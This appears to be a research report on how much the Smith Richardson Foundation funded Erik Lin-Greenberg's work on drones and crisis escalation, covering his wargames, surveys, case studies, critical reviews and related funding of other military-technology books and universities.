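In the book's acknowledgments, Lin-Greenberg (2025) thanks seven organizations for funding research trips, surveys and wargames. He doesn't say what each one gave, but his CV lists an award from each.

| Funder | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz Foundation for Social Policy | 2017 | $12,500 |
| Eisenhower Institute | 2017 | $10,000 |
| Smith Richardson Foundation | 2017 | $7,500 |
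| Morris Abrams family | 2018 | $6,000 |
| Columbia University | 2016 | $2,500 |
| Harriman Institute | 2016 | $2,200 |
| Tobin Project | 2016 | $1,000 |

The foundation supplied 18 percent of this $41,700. Its share of the full cost was lower, because that figure leaves out Lin-Greenberg's teaching fellowship at Columbia and his year at Stanford. In *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), the dissertation that became the book, Lin-Greenberg also thanks Stanford and the Department of Veterans Affairs for funding. MIT's Security Studies Program later supported the book's publication, according to the MIT News article *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*.

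The award was a World Politics and Statecraft Fellowship, which the foundation gives competitively to doctoral students. It is the only Smith Richardson award on the CV, so it is almost certainly the support that Lin-Greenberg acknowledges. It would be hard to identify from a tax return alone, because a quarter of the foundation's grants are for $7,500 or less, according to Kindora.

The fellowship covers many subjects besides technology. Another winner, Mayumi Fukushima, was writing about how unequal allies manipulate one another, according to MIT Political Science's *Winners Announced*. Lin-Greenberg had been working on his subject before the foundation funded him. His CV lists a 2015 article on escalation after Turkey shot down a Russian bomber and a 2016 article expressing doubt that a new declaration on drone exports would slow the spread of drones. The foundation seems to have picked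 a project already under way, so it probably had little influence on the argument.

### More confrontations, less retaliation

Many scholars expect drones to make war more likely, because a leader who can use force without risking a pilot's life has less reason to hold back and the public has less reason to object. Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones will lead states to use force more often, but disputes the claim that the extra confrontations will grow into larger conflicts.

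He opens with a pair of incidents from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, attacked a Turkish supply convoy and announced sanctions.

Lin-Greenberg gives two reasons why a government would respond less strongly to losing a drone. First, the loss does little harm, so the government has less need to destroy the weapon responsible or prove its resolve. Second, losing a machine provokes less anger, and angry people take more risks. A government can also keep quiet about a lost drone more easily than about a dead or captured pilot.

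The book extends the argument beyond retaliation for lost drones. Drones can collect intelligence that helps leaders avoid a dangerous confrontation, and a drone attack may offend the target state's honor less than an attack by a crewed aircraft, according to *Erik Lin-Greenberg, "The Remote Revolution"*, New Books Network's summary for an interview with the author.

But restraint can also lead countries to shoot down more drones, because they expect no retaliation. In one of Lin-Greenberg's surveys, officers were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian-made Shahed 129 drone than an equally threatening crewed Su-25 jet, according to Alnajar's short review of the book in the *Journal of Peace Research*.

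### The wargames

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) describes an experiment made up of seven wargames with 28 players who had military experience. Lin-Greenberg ran an experiment because real crises differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of having a pilot on board. Lin-Greenberg credits the Smith Richardson Foundation, the Horowitz Foundation and the Eisenhower Institute.

The games were tabletop exercises with no opposing team. Each team had three to five players, who acted as planners at a US air operations center. They read about Dakastan, a fictional US ally in a territorial dispute with neighboring Katunia. Katunian forces had just shot down with a missile an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage had landed in Katunia. The players had 30 minutes to write a response plan for their commander while a note-taker recorded the discussion.

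Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned the players to one of two versions of the scenario. Four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone. The other three lost an MC-12, a crewed plane with a similar job, and all four people aboard died.

All three teams that lost the crewed plane recommended military strikes, while none of the four drone teams did. Two of the three chose to bomb Katunian military facilities, and the third planned to attack any forces that interfered with recovering the bodies. One drone team wanted to condemn Katunia at the United Nations, threaten sanctions and send fighter escorts with later drone flights. Another proposed a show of force near the border.

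The discussions fit the explanation fairly well. Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Players who had lost a crew talked about never abandoning the dead. On one of those teams, a cyber officer argued for moving forces into position first and striking only if Katunia did not back down. The officer's teammates rejected the idea and chose to hit a single missile site from friendly airspace.

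The drone teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg had predicted about looking weak and inviting further attacks. They wanted to respond, but thought diplomacy or a show of force would be enough.

Seven games is a very small sample, but the split between the two groups was complete. If three of the teams would have chosen strikes regardless of which aircraft they lost, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed group only one time in 35. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result provides little evidence of whether civilian leaders, officers from other countries or players facing a different crisis would behave the same way. Lin-Greenberg recommends further games with civilians and with participants from outside the United States.

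The games also compared the loss of a drone with the deaths of four Americans, so they can't separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of having a crew aboard. Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar incident but varied whether the pilot of the crewed aircraft died, fell into enemy hands or was rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot survived.

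A harder problem is that the games ended with the American plan. No Katunian team replied to it, so the games show only that the players' first response was milder. It is reasonable to assume that the crisis would then have died down, but the games did not test this.

### Evidence from real crises

The book's two main historical case studies are US reconnaissance flights during the Cold War and Israel's recent campaign against Iran and its allies. During the Cold War, the United States usually refused to acknowledge lost drones, even when its rivals paraded the wreckage through their capitals. But when North Korea shot down a crewed reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, the United States mobilized a large force.

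In one incident from the Israeli case, Syria shot down an Israeli F-16 in February 2018 and the pilot lived. Israel then reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defenses, according to Alnajar. This matches the survey result, although Israel may have had other reasons for such a large attack.

A more recent American example is from 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike.

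These historical comparisons have a weakness, since leaders may react mildly because they send drones mainly on missions with lower stakes. Lin-Greenberg replies that China flies drones over disputed seas and the United States has sent them to the Baltic region, and that a rival can escalate whatever the sender intended. These examples show that drones fly on some important missions, but not that the missions in his cases were equally important. The wargames are better evidence on this point because both groups faced the same crisis.

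### Whether drones reduce violence overall

The strongest criticism is Alnajar's objection that Lin-Greenberg never combines "more frequent" and "less escalatory" into a judgment on the total amount of violence. If drones tripled the number of confrontations between two rivals and halved the chance that each one led to war, the number of wars would still rise by half.

The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger. The wargames and surveys measure how people respond to a single incident, so they can't be used to estimate how many incidents occur each year. New Books Network's summary is therefore wrong to say that the findings "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilizing than people commonly argue.

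Lin-Greenberg writes that the remote revolution "does not suggest that drones prevent war", and he warns of a moral hazard, since leaders who see drones as cheap may start more confrontations. According to MIT News, he calls his predictions probabilistic. But these qualifications leave Alnajar's question open, because a reader deciding whether to welcome the spread of drones needs at least a rough idea of their overall effect.

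The gap matters most for arms exports, where Lin-Greenberg suggests reconsidering restrictions on selling drones. Elsewhere in the book, as Alnajar points out, Lin-Greenberg concedes that drones shrink the range of peaceful settlements. In the standard bargaining model of war, that range is the set of deals both sides prefer to fighting. Its width equals their combined cost of war, so a lower cost leaves fewer such deals. Anyone arguing for more exports would have to show that restraint after a shootdown outweighs this effect.

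UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, is more worried. It warns that using armed drones could worsen a crisis or even cause one. It also warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force, a point on which Lin-Greenberg largely agrees.

Alnajar also criticizes the book for ending its systematic case studies in May 2022, before the fighting between Israel and Hezbollah in the fall of 2024 and Russia's bombardment of Ukrainian cities with Shahed drones. Lin-Greenberg can fairly answer that his theory is about crises short of war, which would exclude the bombardment of Ukraine. Iran's drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 is harder to exclude, because it was the kind of confrontation between states that the theory is meant to explain.

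Lin-Greenberg told MIT News that the effect of greater autonomy is still unknown. The players in his wargames reacted to the loss of a remotely piloted aircraft, so the experiments don't show how a government would respond to an attack by a machine that had chosen its own target. A government might find such an attack easier to excuse as a malfunction, or more alarming because nobody seemed to be in control.

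### Reception

The dissertation won a prize from the American Political Science Association in 2020, and the book won two of the association's awards in 2026. One was for books on foreign policy, according to MIT Security Studies Program's *The Remote Revolution* (2026), and the other was for books on conflict, according to MIT Center for International Studies' *Erik Lin-Greenberg receives 2026 Best Book Award* (2026). Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who has written with Lin-Greenberg, called the book "incredible".

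The military press noticed the research long before the book came out. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) quoted Lin-Greenberg as saying that a commander with two similar aircraft would often send the one without a crew to reduce risk. His CV lists talks at the headquarters of US Air Forces in Europe, the State Department, the Army War College and the Naval War College, but it doesn't give their subjects or mention any testimony to Congress. He has had plenty of access to officials, partly through his military career, but there is no clear sign that the book has changed a policy.

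Reviewing the book in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, Schleusener accepts that drones make force easier to use and wants Congress to compensate with tighter controls. He proposes that authority for semiautonomous lethal action expire every two years unless Congress renews it, and that a named person be responsible for every lethal action by a remote or autonomous system. Lin-Greenberg's research supports Schleusener's concern about the decision to use force, but it doesn't test whether either rule would work.

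### Other work on AI and military technology

Lin-Greenberg, who received a fellowship from the foundation, wrote more directly about AI in a 2020 essay on AI and alliances. It appeared in a *Policy Roundtable* collection introduced by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues. He argued that allies may be reluctant to share the sensitive data that military AI needs. Public opinion could also divide them, since 72 percent of Germans opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans. The collection credits its funding to the Carnegie Corporation, not the Smith Richardson Foundation.

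*The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, is closer to the subject of autonomous weapons, but no funding credit found so far links it to the foundation. Schneider and Macdonald argue that beliefs about military revolutions and about avoiding casualties shaped which unmanned weapons the United States bought. Hutto praised their history in a review for Air University, the Air Force's center for military education. He was less convinced that determined individuals drove the choices, because wars and other outside events seemed to decide which individuals succeeded.

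The Hoover Institution, where Schneider works, held a launch for the book in Washington. The University of Denver reports that Minerva, a Pentagon program for social science, gave $1 million to a related multi-university study of military autonomy that included Macdonald. That grant doesn't show who paid for the book.

Tai Ming Cheung's *Innovate to Dominate* (2022) has a stronger possible link to the foundation, which gave the University of California, San Diego, a grant in 2009 for a book by Cheung on Chinese military innovation. *Innovate to Dominate* is on a similar subject, but it came out 13 years later, and Cheung may have changed his plans or found other funders. Only a credit in the book or a statement from Cheung, his publisher or the foundation could confirm the connection.

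The same test applies to several other books that would suit the foundation's interests. They include Edward Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, on AI and nuclear war; Chris Miller's *Chip War*, on the struggle over semiconductors; Andrew Krepinevich's *The Origins of Victory*, on military innovation; and Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, on how new technologies spread through economies. A Strategy and Policy Fellows award is $60,000, eight times the amount of Lin-Greenberg's fellowship, so it would contribute much more to such a book than his fellowship did to his.

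### Grants to universities

The foundation's largest recent university grants are far bigger than its fellowships, but their subjects are unknown. Kindora's list includes $1,426,659 for four universities where Lin-Greenberg has studied or worked. Kindora dates the payments to 2025, but they were probably made a year earlier, as with the think tank grants.

| University | Grants listed by Kindora | Lin-Greenberg's connection |
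|---|---|---|
| Stanford | $674,316 (two grants) | Fellow, 2018–2019 |
| Columbia | $256,022 | PhD, 2019 |
| MIT | $250,548 | Faculty member since 2020 |
| Dartmouth | $245,773 | Fellow, 2022–2023 |

These payments are almost certainly unrelated to his research. His CV lists no Smith Richardson money after 2017, but it does list $65,750 in 2024 from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, nearly nine times his Smith Richardson fellowship. The Stanford grants are equally weak evidence that the foundation supported Schneider's book, even though the Hoover Institution is part of the university.

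The same list shows similar totals for other universities, including $424,083 for Berkeley and $400,000 for Harvard, each from two grants. Any of this money may have come from the foundation's domestic program, so MIT's $250,548 could have funded either security research, such as work on missiles, or domestic research, such as work on schools.
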